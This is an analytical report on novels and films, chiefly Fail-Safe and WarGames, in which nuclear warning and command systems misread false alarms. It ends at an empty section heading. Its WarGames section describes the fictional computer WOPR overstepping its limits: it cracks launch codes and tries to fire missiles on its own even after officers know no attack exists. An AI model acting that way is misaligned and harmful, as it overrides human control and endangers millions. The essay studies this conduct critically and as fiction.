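# Stories in which a military computer mistakes a false warning for nuclear attack

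## What must a reader know about nuclear warning and launch?

Since the 1950s, novels, films, television dramas and games have told the story of a military computer that mistakes a fault, a simulation or an exercise for a nuclear attack and brings the world within minutes of war. The suspense depends on real arrangements for nuclear warning and launch. The United States built most of its own piecemeal during the Cold War and still relies on them, and some of them use ageing equipment.

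Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by making sure the attacker would suffer unbearable damage in return. Strategists distinguish a first strike, a nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's forces before it can use them, from a second strike, the retaliation that follows once enemy missiles are in flight or have landed. A country that could lose its missiles and its leaders in a first strike cannot credibly threaten a second, so governments spend heavily on surviving a surprise attack. They also have to prevent a launch that nobody ordered. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe this requirement as "always/never", meaning that the forces must always be able to carry out a president's order and must never launch without one or by accident. These demands conflict, because every safeguard against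 a mistaken launch can also delay or block a real order.

### From sensor to launch crew

An early warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and staff that detect missile launches and report them to commanders. In the American system, a warning usually starts when infrared satellites detect the heat of a rising missile's exhaust about a minute after launch. The satellites send the data to ground stations, which immediately pass it to NORAD (the joint US–Canadian warning command in Colorado), Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon (Knight-Boyle 2025, *All the King's Weapons*).

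Computers compare the heat with the signatures of earlier missile launches, but the comparison is imperfect. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained that other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar infrared traces. A system sensitive enough to miss no launch will also detect many of these other sources. Duty officers see the results on a display. In 1980, officers outside NORAD had two displays of submarine-launched missiles, one with data straight from the sensors and one with data NORAD had processed, so they could compare the two.

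The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes a further check, officially called "dual phenomenology," in which the system draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, typically infrared satellites and ground radar. Whatever fools a heat sensor should not also fool a radar. Waiting for both causes a delay, because the radars cannot see a missile from Russia until roughly ten minutes into its flight.

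When the data hint at a threat, people talk. Hart and Goldwater set out three levels of conference:

- A missile display conference links the duty officers at the command posts, who evaluate what the sensors have picked up.
- A threat assessment conference adds senior figures such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and starts the first steps to protect the forces.
- A missile attack conference brings in the president.

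Their counts indicate how common ambiguous warnings were. In the eighteen months to the end of June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147, about two a week, over detections that might have threatened North America. Four times they escalated to a threat assessment conference, but nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

If a warning did survive all this, it would reach one person. The US president holds sole launch authority, the power to order the use of nuclear weapons, and needs no one's agreement. A military aide stays close by with a briefcase of prepared strike plans and communications equipment, and the president carries a card whose code proves his identity to the command center. Bruce Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, drew up a schedule for a Russian attack with land-based missiles:

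| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the missiles' heat |
| 4 | Warning teams report their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | At medium or high confidence, staff alert the president and dial in advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles; warning teams confirm the attack |
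| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order and proves his identity; the Pentagon transmits the order |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order, unlock the missiles and send the launch signal |
| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

On this schedule the president hears of the attack, and may already be looking at strike options, before the radars can confirm it or rule it out. Knight-Boyle points out that a president could order a launch without waiting for them.

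Estimates of the time left to decide whether to launch vary. Blair's schedule allows about seven minutes between the briefing and the order. The Congressional Research Service, in a separate paper on launch authority, reports analysts' estimates of less than ten minutes. Jeffrey Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best, because confirming that the attack is real takes up so much of the half hour.

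All of this assumes missiles fired from Russian soil. The infrared satellites that the United States introduced around 1970 gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of those, up from about 15 with the radars of the early 1960s, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Submarines can fire from much closer, and a 1960s system that watched for launches off the North American coast gave between three and seven minutes' warning. In October 1979, a false report of a submarine missile off Oregon reached Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, he later described wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". That was too little time to complete Blair's schedule.

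In the last step, the crew carries out the launch order, which is only about 150 characters long. The order gives the plan, the time, the codes that unlock the missiles and the codes that prove it is genuine. Crews check this last set of codes against a card from a locked safe. In a Minuteman launch center, the underground post that controls land-based missiles, two officers then turn their keys at the same moment. This two-person rule keeps anyone from firing a weapon alone. On a submarine, four people have to take part.

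The two-person rule guards well against a rogue officer or an accident at a console, but it protects against less than it seems to. Five two-officer crews share a squadron of 50 missiles, and Knight-Boyle notes that the "votes" of any two crews are enough to launch, so the missiles would still go if the other six officers refused. The rule also doesn't apply to the president, who can order a launch alone. It does nothing to stop a genuine order that a president gives on false information, because such an order passes every test of authenticity. Once the missiles leave, nobody can recall or disarm them.

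### Why the system rewards speed

Launch on warning means firing missiles in response to warning data, before any enemy warhead has landed. American officials often prefer the phrase "launch under attack". The pressure to launch early comes from the vulnerability of missiles in silos. Bombers can take off and submarines at sea can hide, but silo missiles stay in place, and the enemy knows exactly where they are. If a large attack is on its way, a president has only minutes to use those missiles or risk losing them. Every minute officers spend checking the warning leaves less time to decide, which favours acting on incomplete information.

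How much this matters is disputed. Knight-Boyle argues that the posture creates a use-it-or-lose-it mindset that may predispose a president to launch. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) argue that the danger is much smaller. They stress that successive administrations have kept the option without relying on it, because submarines would survive to retaliate. In their view, only a massive attack that looked likely to succeed would create real pressure. They also observe that officers have correctly identified every past false alarm (a warning of attack when no attack is under way) before it came to a presidential decision.

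That record is only partly reassuring. One safeguard that Chambers and colleagues list is that analysts consider whether an attack makes sense given the international situation. This will lead them to dismiss most false alarms when things are calm, but it makes a false alarm more believable during a crisis. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's view that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone worse at a tenser time.

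A country that fears a disarming attack can prepare to launch quickly, or it can build a system able to retaliate after its leaders are dead. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, says fear of a strike on leaders and communications led the United States to build underground headquarters and an airborne command post. The Soviet Union went further in the 1980s with Perimeter, which could launch a semi-automatic strike under set conditions, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and loss of contact with the leadership. Engineers call a design fail-deadly if damage to the system, or loss of contact with it, leads to launch, and fail-safe if the weapons would stay in their silos.

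### In, on and out of the loop

In discussions of automated weapons, the "loop" is the cycle from detection through decision to firing. With a human in the loop, no weapon fires unless a person decides to fire it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts without human input and nobody is ready to intervene. Delegation means handing a machine some or all of the decision to launch, which moves the human towards being out of the loop. An override is a person's refusal, delay, correction or cancellation of what the machine reports or orders.

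Perimeter is an example of how these labels can overstate human control. According to the National Security Archive, a few officers in a deep bunker still had to send the final signal, so the system had a human in the loop. But those officers would have had no leaders to consult, and they would have had only the system's own conditions to determine when to send it.

The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for every step critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. Computers already supply much of the information for that decision. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, argued in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that artificial intelligence belongs throughout early warning and detection, and that only the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president. Software that gathers or interprets information,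 or recommends action, without authority to launch is decision support. It can report an attack that isn't happening even when a human remains in the loop as the policy requires.

### Why forces rehearse with realistic attacks

No crew has ever taken a warning through to a real retaliatory launch, so crews have to learn through practice. Chambers and colleagues report that the military routinely exercises the system to check that it works and to keep its people ready. An exercise that looks false prepares officers poorly, so it needs to show them the numbers and messages they would see in a war, at the same speed.

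Rehearsals also have to prepare officers for surprises. Hart and Goldwater accepted that officers under such pressure need checklists, but doubted that anyone could write one for every scenario. They asked whether the training left enough room for judgment. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he occasionally put his staff through scenarios that were not in their planning guidance, to get them used to reacting when they had guessed wrong.

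The more realistic an exercise is, the more it looks like an attack. Blair writes that he personally knows of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly passed on a practice launch order as a real one. An exercise can also confuse the other side. Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983, imitated nuclear launch procedures so closely that Soviet commanders may have feared it was cover for a real attack, according to a US intelligence review that the National Security Archive quotes.

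### Four types of story

Stories differ in where this chain fails. In a misreading story, war threatens because a machine or the people relying on it wrongly conclude that an attack has begun. *WarGames* (1983) is the best-known example. In a story of mechanical fault, such as *Fail-Safe* (a 1962 novel and a 1964 film), a broken part sends or garbles an order. Stories of automatic retaliation involve a fail-deadly device that nobody can call off, and *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) is the standard example. In a takeover story, a machine deliberately uses nuclear weapons for its own ends, as Skynet does in the *Terminator* films.

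The types overlap, since a broken part can either put a false attack on a screen or send a false order. This report is mainly about misreading and uses the other types for comparison. Misreading stories also need the least invention, because the machine need not be malicious or, in some stories, even defective. They need only realistic data in the wrong place and too little time to check it.

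## How did accidental nuclear war become a story about machines?

Many early stories of nuclear war blamed people under strain. In Kris Neville's "Cold War" (1949), the stress of guarding the ultimate deterrent makes a military crew crack and launch an attack. By the end of 1962, the best-known accidental war in fiction began with a blown electrical component. The shift from mad officers to faulty machines was not entirely steady, however. A 1952 novel already had computers running a world war, six years before the most influential story about a rogue general. In *Nuclear Holocausts*, a survey of atomic war in fiction, Brians also found that computer malfunctions set off fewer fictional wars than one might suppose.

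The clearer change is in which human decisions cause the harm. In the older pattern, an officer does something forbidden during a crisis, while in the later one the officers follow their training and the harm comes from instructions written long before.

### War by computer, war by general

Bernard Wolfe's *Limbo* (1952) takes place in 1990, eighteen years after the outbreak of a third world war run by computers. Each superpower has a machine named EMSIAC, after ENIAC, the American military computer unveiled in 1946. The two machines conduct the war like a game of chess and send the troops their orders on ticker tape.

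In Bernard Wolfe's *Limbo*, war follows a decision by Russia and America, and nobody mistakes a false alarm for an attack. Seed (1997), in *Deconstructing the Body Politic in Bernard Wolfe's Limbo*, quotes the passage, in which the two countries came to a "hallucinated decision" in 1970 that they could not exist on the same planet. Ryder (2020), in *EMSIAC Wars*, describes the computers as leading the world into war, but in Wolfe's passage they do the fighting after the two countries have decided.

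Ryder's main argument still holds. The computers are scapegoats, because people designed them and soldiers chose to obey the printouts. Wolfe shows that refusal was possible. His hero, a surgeon named Martine, steals a plane, smashes its EMSIAC printer when it prints an order to stop, and escapes. The survivors still blame the machines. They have their own limbs amputated to curb the urge to fight, and many then fit artificial ones that make them more dangerous than before. Wolfe's account of how a war might start is thin, but he had already seen how convenient it would be to blame a computer.

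Peter George, a former RAF officer, published the novel *Red Alert* in Britain in 1958 as *Two Hours to Doom*, under the name Peter Bryant. In it, Brigadier General Quinten, who commands an American bomber base, sends his whole wing to attack the Soviet Union. He uses a war plan that allows a commander at his level to retaliate if a Soviet first strike has wiped out the government in Washington, though no such strike has happened.

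People tend to remember General Quinten as a madman, probably because of the deranged general in *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's film of the novel. Allen (2017) shows in *The Reader on Red Alert* that George wrote Quinten as physically ill but sane. He wants to strike first because he reasons that Soviet intercontinental missiles are nearly ready, and that the Soviets can win the war if their missiles become operational even two days before the American ones. His subordinate Major Howard finds this argument hard to answer. After Quinten kills himself, Howard works out the recall code from the general's notebook but hesitates before using it.

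The code brings back every surviving bomber except the *Alabama Angel*, whose damaged radio cannot receive it. While it flies on, the president offers the Soviets Atlantic City in exchange for the city they may lose. The plane crashes and its bombs explode away from any town, but the Soviet leader still demands an American city. He gives way only when his ambassador persuades him that the president isn't bluffing in threatening a wider war.

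The damaged radio matters, but most of the danger comes from a rule that gave a local commander the means to start a war. In the last pages, the ambassador predicts that war will become pointless once both sides have missiles that "automatically retaliate". According to Allen, the film scholar Peter Krämer takes this as the novel's solution. Allen disagrees, because luck and one tactful diplomat have only just prevented a catastrophe, and nothing in the plot guarantees either of them next time. Allen's reading fits the plot better. Still, a thriller writer in 1958 could present automatic retaliation as reassuring, which would have been harder a few years later.

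### Schelling on accidents and decisions

In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, the Harvard economist Thomas Schelling (1960) complained that analysts had left accidental war to the novelists. Of the three novels he looked at, Nevil Shute's *On the Beach* and Pat Frank's *Alas, Babylon* are mostly about the aftermath, and he found them sketchy on how war began. *Red Alert* impressed him much more. He wrote that it "exceeds in thoughtfulness any nonfiction available on how war might start".

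He assumed that George had invented the crucial details about Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American nuclear bombers. But he admired George for making the problem hard, as a good mystery writer does, and for concentrating on the system more than on personalities. He also thought the bargaining between the two governments deserved attention, because it raised a question that strategists had neglected, namely what determines whether an accident leads to war.

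Schelling answered that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." After an accident, a government still has to decide whether to go to war, and its decision depends on what it expects to happen if it waits. A leader who believes that striking first brings an enormous advantage will be under great pressure to act on a doubtful warning. He will also assume that the enemy feels the same pressure, which gives him another reason to hurry. If striking an hour sooner brought no advantage, both sides could wait for better evidence.

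Schelling therefore distinguished forces prone to accidents from forces prone to accidental war. Keeping armed bombers in the air might cause more accidents than keeping them on the ground but still make accidental war less likely, because a government with some of its bombers safely airborne doesn't have to react at once to an ambiguous radar signal. For the same reason, he preferred spending on forces that can survive an attack to spending on warning systems that require an instant response. He also wanted governments to have ways to tell each other quickly that an accident was an accident.

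His slogan fits Quinten, who decides to start a war, and the leaders who decide how to respond, but it works less well if nobody makes a decision once the crisis has begun. A novelist had already imagined a crisis of that kind.

### Level 7: the button without the decision

Mordecai Roshwald's *Level 7* (1959) is the diary of an officer known only as X-127, who lives deep underground and whose job is to push the buttons that fire his unnamed country's missiles. One day the order comes and he pushes them. The war lasts two hours and 58 minutes. He learns afterwards that it began with an accident and that the rest was a series of automatic responses. Within four months the contamination has spread down through the shelters and everyone is dead.

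Scholars differ slightly on the cause of the war. Brians writes that the enemy starts it by accident and the other side's machines continue it, and he treats this as a warning about the policy of launch on warning. Seed attributes the war to errors in the defence computers. In both accounts, no leader ever weighs the evidence.

X-127 pushes the buttons, so there is nominally a human in the loop, but he only carries out an order that the system has produced, and his superiors chose him because he could behave like a machine. Schelling's slogan could still hold if we place the decision earlier, when somebody designed the system to respond automatically. That seems right, but it changes the remedy. Better information during the crisis would not have helped, because nobody was in a position to use it.

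John Brunner imagined the opposite outcome in *The Brink*, published the same year. A Russian rocket crashes near an American missile site, and bombers set off to retaliate. An officer realises that the rocket was a spacecraft off course and recalls the bombers, and he is accused of treason for doing so.

### Fail-Safe, link by link

The most famous fictional machine accident of the period grew out of a short story. Harvey Wheeler, a political scientist, published "Of Bombs And Men: Abraham '59" in the magazine *Dissent* in early 1959 under the pen name F. B. Aiken. In its opening, a narrator close to the president recalls theorists who claimed that computers could calculate the outcome of a war in advance. One of them had "proved" that the United States should trade away its bomber force while the Russians would still give something in return, and the narrator remembers laughing. Here the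 computer is a forecasting tool, and the danger is that leaders will mistake a calculation for a fact.

Wheeler then wrote *Fail-Safe* with another political scientist, Eugene Burdick. The *Saturday Evening Post* serialised it in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, and the book came out on 22 October, the day President Kennedy told the public about the Soviet missiles in Cuba. According to Kirkus Reviews (1962), the book's question was whether a mechanical failure could "spark a world war".

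The story takes place in 1967. A "fail-safe point" is a place on the way to the Soviet Union where bombers must wait for a further order before they go on. The chain of events runs as follows:

| Link | What happens | Machine error or human rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Unidentified aircraft | Radar detects an off-course airliner, then loses it | Neither: the aircraft is real, but staff can't yet identify it |
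| Alert | SAC raises its alert level and sends bombers to their fail-safe points | Rule: treat uncertainty as a possible attack |
| Equipment fault | A component fails in a machine at SAC headquarters | Machine error |
| Attack order | A false attack code reaches the six planes of Group Six | Machine error, which a rule then turns into a valid order |
| Failed check | Soviet jamming stops the group's commander from confirming the order by radio | Soviet action, and a rule that lets him go on without an answer |
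| Failed recall | The commander ignores the president's own voice | Rule: treat a late recall as an enemy trick |
| Failed interception | American fighters run out of fuel, and Soviet defences miss two bombers | Physical limits and distrust |
| Bargain | The president destroys New York to match the loss of Moscow | Human decision |

Only one piece of equipment breaks, and all it does is send a wrong message. Staff have already identified the airliner, and the other bombers are turning for home. The message leads to an attack because a code appears on a box in the cockpit and matches the codes the pilots carry, and the crew are instructed to accept a match as proof. Their procedure can confirm that the code is correct but not that anyone meant to send it.

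Brians blames Soviet jamming for the technical failure, so that both countries share the guilt, but Time magazine's plot summary mentions only a blown condenser, a part that stores electric charge. Whatever caused the fault, the jamming also blocks the call when the commander, Colonel Grady, tries to check the order with headquarters. He hears nothing and concludes that war has begun. Once the code has arrived, losing contact makes an attack more likely, so the arrangement is fail-deadly despite its name.

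The recall fails because crews learn to ignore late appeals, a rule that once seemed sensible because an enemy could imitate the president's voice. The rule protects a real order from interference but makes a mistaken one irreversible. The real command system has the same conflict between "always" and "never". Group Six would have gone home without the fault, but a rule that let the president call it back would have saved Moscow even after the fault occurred.

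Trust between the two countries then fails too. The president telephones Khrushchev, explains the mistake and offers to help shoot the planes down. The Soviets hesitate before accepting. When three planes are left, an American general tells the Soviet air defence commander to ignore one because it carries only decoys. The Soviet commander suspects a trick and attacks all three, which helps the two armed bombers get past, and one reaches Moscow. By then, Groteschele, a civilian strategist, has urged the president to follow the accident with a full attack, and an officer at SAC has tried to seize command so that the bombers can continue.

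Machines play no part in the final bargain. The president has an American plane drop four 20-megaton bombs on New York, where his wife is visiting, to convince the Soviets that the attack was a mistake and to prevent a retaliation that would kill far more people. Brians considers this the least persuasive part of the book, much less believable than the mishaps that lead up to it. He reads it as a parody of the strategist Herman Kahn's ideas about limited war.

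The exchange of cities was one of several similarities between the novel *Fail-Safe* and *Red Alert*. George and Kubrick sued for copyright infringement, and the parties settled out of court. Columbia Pictures then released both films in 1964, *Dr. Strangelove* first and Sidney Lumet's *Fail Safe*, starring Henry Fonda as the president, some months later. In 2000 the American network CBS broadcast a live television version of *Fail Safe* in black and white. Lumet's film and the CBS version both keep the novel's basic plot.

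### Do the laws of probability make it inevitable?

Burdick and Wheeler wanted readers to take the book as more than a thriller. In their preface, they called it a "true" story. They conceded that the accident might not happen the way they described, but insisted that "the laws of probability assure us that ultimately it will occur". Burdick told the editor Norman Cousins that he thought such an accident was inevitable "under the present circumstances".

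The arithmetic behind this is sound. If the chance of an accidental war is *p* every year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 per cent, that is about 10 per cent over ten years and 63 per cent over a century. However small *p* is, the total approaches certainty as the number of years grows.

But an accidental war is eventually certain only if the yearly risk stays the same, or at least doesn't shrink too fast. If the risk is 1 per cent in the first year and improvements halve it every year after that, the total chance of an accidental war over all future time stays below 2 per cent. So the laws of probability don't make war certain without a further claim about how the risk changes. Burdick's phrase about present circumstances is closer to the truth than the preface.

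The preface offers something like that further claim: experts agree that an accidental war is possible and that it becomes more probable as the system grows more complex. The first half had some basis. Goldstein and Miller likewise wrote in *Accidental War*, a 1962 essay in *New Left Review*, that all opinions agreed on the "astronomical" potential dangers of an unintended catastrophe. But agreement about how bad such a war would be doesn't supply a value for *p*. The second half is doubtful as a general rule, because extra parts create new ways to fail but some of them are meant to catch failures. Schelling had already pointed out that spending on communications and control can reduce accidents.

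### Hook's attack and the replies

*Fail-Safe* had sold 280,000 copies by the time *Time* attacked it for "falsities and distortions". The magazine's main objection was that Burdick and Wheeler had reversed the real procedure. SAC had no such machines at its headquarters and no such box in the cockpit. At the fail-safe point, each pilot had to turn back unless he received a spoken order to proceed, so the bombers would go home if the radio failed. Only the president could initiate that order, and several levels of command had to authenticate it.

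*Time* gave no source for these facts, but its point is strong. Under the procedure it described, the silence that helps send the planes on to Moscow in the novel would have brought them back.

Sidney Hook, a philosopher at New York University, had made a similar case in a review for the magazine *The New Leader*, which he expanded into a very short book, *The Fail-Safe Fallacy* (1963). He called the novel "intellectually scandalous" and said its authors exaggerated the risks of defending freedom until readers lost sight of a greater danger from the country's enemies. He also resented their treatment of the government's scientific advisers. Time's *Potshots at the Pentagon* similarly described Groteschele as a caricature.

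The argument moved to *The New York Review of Books* in early 1964, after the drama critic Robert Brustein mocked Hook's book in a review of *Dr. Strangelove*. Kenneth Stern, a philosopher at Hook's university, replied that Hook had been correcting a false belief that American bombers lacked a safeguard, not writing literary criticism. Brustein answered that the novel was too trivial to deserve any criticism, and that Hook could not tell imagination from reality (Stern and Brustein, 1964).

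Hook (1964) replied that the book had been presented as sober truth and that he had examined it on those terms. Meyer (1964), of the conservative magazine *National Review*, agreed and called the novel "a tract decked out as cheap melodrama". Brustein ended the exchange with a reply to Josephson, Pickard and colleagues (1964), three correspondents from Columbia University who disliked the tone of the whole dispute. He apologised for having tripled the length of Hook's book, which he said had "seemed much longer", and maintained that nobody except Hook had taken the novel's claims seriously.

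Brustein was wrong on that last point. Burdick and Wheeler made the claims in their preface, Burdick repeated them to an interviewer, and a national magazine published a detailed rebuttal. A novelist is free to invent a safety procedure for a thriller, but Burdick and Wheeler presented theirs as a warning about the real one, so Hook was entitled to check it. His criticism of the mechanism and his objection to the word "inevitable" both hold.

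Hook's political argument is much weaker. In a passage Brustein quoted, Hook supposes that the novel's influence will grow, the hysteria will affect policy and defence spending will fall, and that the Communists will then become bolder and expect concessions in disarmament talks. Each step needs its own evidence, and Hook gives none in the passage. Brustein was right to call this an exaggerated view of cause and effect.

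Refuting one mechanism also doesn't show that the danger is small. Brians observes that critics can always rebut the technical details of such novels. He thinks any particular accidental war is extremely unlikely, and that the horror is that one could happen at all. Schelling had defended this kind of fiction better than Brustein did. He assumed that the details of *Red Alert* were invented and valued the book for making him think about what happens after something goes wrong. *Fail-Safe* also does this quite well, since most of it is about two governments trying to contain a mistake while neither fully trusts the other.

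The safeguard that Hook and *Time* relied on protects against a broken transmitter but, like the two-person rule, not against a president who believes a false alarm. Neither side discussed this limit. *Red Alert* and *Fail-Safe* could leave out that problem because both are about bombers, which take hours to reach their targets and leave time for telephone calls, recall codes and bargains over cities. Missiles allow none of these, so a writer who wanted the same suspense in the missile age had to place the mistake before the launch, in the warning.

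## What happens when a fictional machine takes an exercise for an attack?

*WarGames*, which John Badham directed from a script by Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, opened in the United States on 3 June 1983. For most of the film, the danger comes from false tracks on the screens at NORAD and from officers who believe them, although nobody has fired a missile. Near the end, the computer that generated the tracks starts trying to launch missiles itself. Summaries tend to treat these as one danger, but they come from different errors and the characters have to stop them in different ways.

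### The drill that the crews believed

The film opens with two launch officers arriving at a farmhouse in a blizzard. They pass through a hidden door and lock themselves into a missile launch centre. A warning light comes on, the older officer suggests tapping it, and it goes out. Soon a launch order arrives with the correct codes. The two men have to turn their keys together, but the older one picks up the telephone. "I want somebody on the goddamn phone before I kill 20 million people," he says, in an exchange that the news site Coda Story quotes. His partner points a gun at him, but he still takes his hand off the key.

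The order turns out to be a test of whether crews would obey, and 22 per cent failed to launch. At NORAD, the computer specialist John McKittrick says that the men in the silos know what it means to turn the keys, and he proposes taking them "out of the loop". He wants to replace them with an existing computer called WOPR (War Operation Plan Response, pronounced "whopper"), which simulates world wars day and night, estimates the damage, counts the dead and looks for ways to improve its score. Under his plan, as the technology newsletter IT Brew describes it, an electronic relay would carry out WOPR's recommendations.

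So the first people in the film to take an exercise for an attack are the launch crews, as their superiors intended. The officers who refused to launch failed the test, although no attack was under way and a real launch would have been a catastrophe. Mandel (2021), in *Is this a game, or is it real?*, a close reading of the film, points out that the older officer knows machines can fail and is less inclined to trust his instruments. But his refusal was not a reliable safeguard, because he had no way to tell from inside the launch centre whether the order was a mistake, and he would presumably have refused a genuine one too.

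The 22 per cent would also matter less in a real missile squadron, where votes from any two of the five crews are enough to launch. That rule had already largely solved the problem McKittrick is removing people to solve. If each crew independently had a 22 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least two would go ahead would be 1 − 0.22⁵ − 5 × 0.78 × 0.22⁴, or about 99 per cent.

### The game on the wall

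David Lightman, a Seattle schoolboy who has already used his home computer to change his grades, wants to play a California company's new games. His computer dials one number after another until a system answers without identifying itself. Its list of games begins with harmless ones and ends with "Global Thermonuclear War". David learns that Stephen Falken, an early researcher in artificial intelligence, designed the system, and guesses that the password is "Joshua", the name of Falken's dead son. The program suggests chess, but David insists on the war game. He plays the Soviet side and chooses American cities as his targets.

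He has reached WOPR. In the command post under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, a siren sounds and the screens show incoming Soviet missiles. An official runs in shouting that it is a simulation, and the officers call off the alert.

The officers now know that their own computer can put an imaginary attack on the screens, which should make them doubt the next one, but they believe it. David has broken the connection, but WOPR keeps playing, and the officers haven't stopped its games from reaching the warning screens. Over the following days these show Soviet bombers and submarines moving into position. General Beringer, who commands NORAD, raises the alert level step by step. The FBI arrests David and brings him to the mountain, where he realises what is happening. McKittrick suspects him of working for the Soviets and doesn't listen.

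A critic in Film Threat's *Footage Fetishes* finds this hard to accept. He asks how NORAD runs its own war games, how the technicians ended earlier simulations, and why David doesn't try typing "stop". The complaint is fair, since a label on every simulated track would have ended the plot in the first half-hour, and the film never explains why there isn't one. But the premise needs only one careless design choice, showing practice data and live data on the same display with nothing to tell them apart.

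David escapes and, with his classmate Jennifer, finds Falken living under another name on an island off Oregon. Falken thinks nuclear war is inevitable and as pointless as tic-tac-toe between two experienced players, but they persuade him to return to NORAD. By then the screens show a full Soviet first strike with hundreds of missiles, and the officers are preparing to retaliate.

Falken has no technical proof that the attack is false. He argues that it makes no sense, because an attack on that scale would bring total retaliation and destroy the Soviet Union. He tells Beringer that the tracks are phantoms, a "computer-enhanced hallucination". Beringer decides to wait. His staff keep a line open to three of the bases that the first missiles are expected to hit: Elmendorf in Alaska, Grand Forks in North Dakota and Loring in Maine. The screens show the missiles landing, but then an airman comes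 on the line and says, "We're still here."

A story about a misread warning would ordinarily end there, but WOPR now tries one combination after another to find the launch codes. The silos have no crews who could refuse to launch. The technicians can't log in to cancel the countdown, and they are afraid to disconnect the machine because the system is fail-deadly, meaning that a shutdown would trigger a launch. David and Falken have WOPR play tic-tac-toe against itself, and every game is a draw. WOPR finds the last of the codes, runs through all its plans for nuclear war, finds no winner in any of them and gives up control of the missiles. It calls the war a strange game in which "the only winning move is not to play", and offers Falken a game of chess.

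### Two errors

The officers know that a game differs from a war, but they can't tell which one they are looking at. Coda Story observes that people discussing *WarGames* usually focus on the computer that nearly fires the weapons and overlook the false data that the commanders take for real. Even if the machine only provided decision support, a general who trusted it could still start a war.

WOPR misunderstands what its own actions do. It isn't deceived by the false tracks, which it produced. It is trying to win a game while connected to real missiles, and nothing in its program distinguishes a move in the game from a launch. When David asks whether this is a game or real, the program answers, "What's the difference?" Mandel quotes the historian Paul Edwards, who compares the program to a child at play who neither understands reality nor has any stake in it.

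When the airman answers, Beringer and his officers learn that there has been no attack, which is what they were waiting to find out. WOPR continues anyway, because its actions don't depend on whether the attack is real. The most dangerous part of the film therefore comes after everyone in the room knows the truth.

Mandel is more sympathetic to the program's answer. She divides the climax in two, much as the errors do: the officers must first disbelieve what the screens show, and then read the screens as evidence of what the program is doing. From this and the history of computer games, she argues that the program's question is more pressing than David's, because games and screens are now so mixed with ordinary life that the line between the two may not matter much. That may be right about games, but in a command post the difference is whether millions of people die, and the whole plot depends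 on Beringer insisting on it.

The two errors also call for different safeguards. The film slightly overstates how reliable one of them is by implying that crews in the silos would have stopped WOPR at the end. Once it had found the codes, WOPR could have sent those crews a valid order, and 78 per cent of crews obeyed one in the opening test. Keeping a human in the loop would have forced WOPR to deceive people again, but would not have guaranteed that they refused.

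### What the writers found out

Lasker and Parkes started with an idea about a scientist and his successor, rather than a computer or a war. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, Lasker recalls watching a documentary about the physicist Stephen Hawking, after whom Falken is named, and wondering what would happen if Hawking solved his greatest problem but could no longer tell anyone. Such a man would need a successor, and Lasker imagined a delinquent boy who was too clever for his surroundings.

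According to Mental Floss' *15 Surprising Facts About WarGames*, research in 1979 led the film's two writers to Peter Schwartz, a futurist at the Stanford Research Institute, who connected their clever boy character with the young people then playing computer games. Schwartz also linked games to the military, and that link became the film's central idea. He later said that these young people were inventing a new world and that games bound them together. The writers considered other military plots, including one about an intelligent program in charge of a laser in space, but dropped that one as too speculative.

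Lasker and Parkes also needed a way for David to get into NORAD's computers. Lasker lived near the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the Pentagon, and met the computer scientist Willis Ware there. Officials claimed that NORAD's computers had no outside connections. Lasker remembers Ware calling this "a load of malarkey", because people who wanted to work from home at the weekend would leave a connection open. A friend of Parkes then told the two writers that computers could communicate over telephone lines, which neither had known.

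The blog post *A Story Well Told* (2023) calls *WarGames* one of the more believable films about computers but counts a break-in at NORAD among its less credible details. Ware is a more reliable source on this point because, according to the technology lawyer Kevin Bankston in the same oral history, he had designed some of NORAD's systems and had been warning the Pentagon about intruders for years. When President Reagan asked his top general whether such a thing could really happen, his officials also took the question to be about break-ins.

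Ware's answer explains how an outsider might reach a military computer, but not how a game on that computer could appear on the warning screens as an attack. The misreading depends on that step, and the writers had better support for it than any adviser's opinion, because NORAD's real screens had shown a training scenario as an attack in November 1979.

The writers also heard from General James Hartinger, the head of NORAD and the model for Beringer, who took them for a drink after a tour of the base. Lasker recalls Hartinger complaining that the Defense Department kept pressing him to take people out of the loop to speed everything up. Hartinger said that there had been false alarms, and that he slept well because he knew he was in charge. Lasker told this story decades later, and it fits his film's message so neatly that the exact words may be unreliable. Even so, it suggests that McKittrick's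 proposal exaggerated an argument the writers had heard about from Hartinger.

### A drill answered with real weapons

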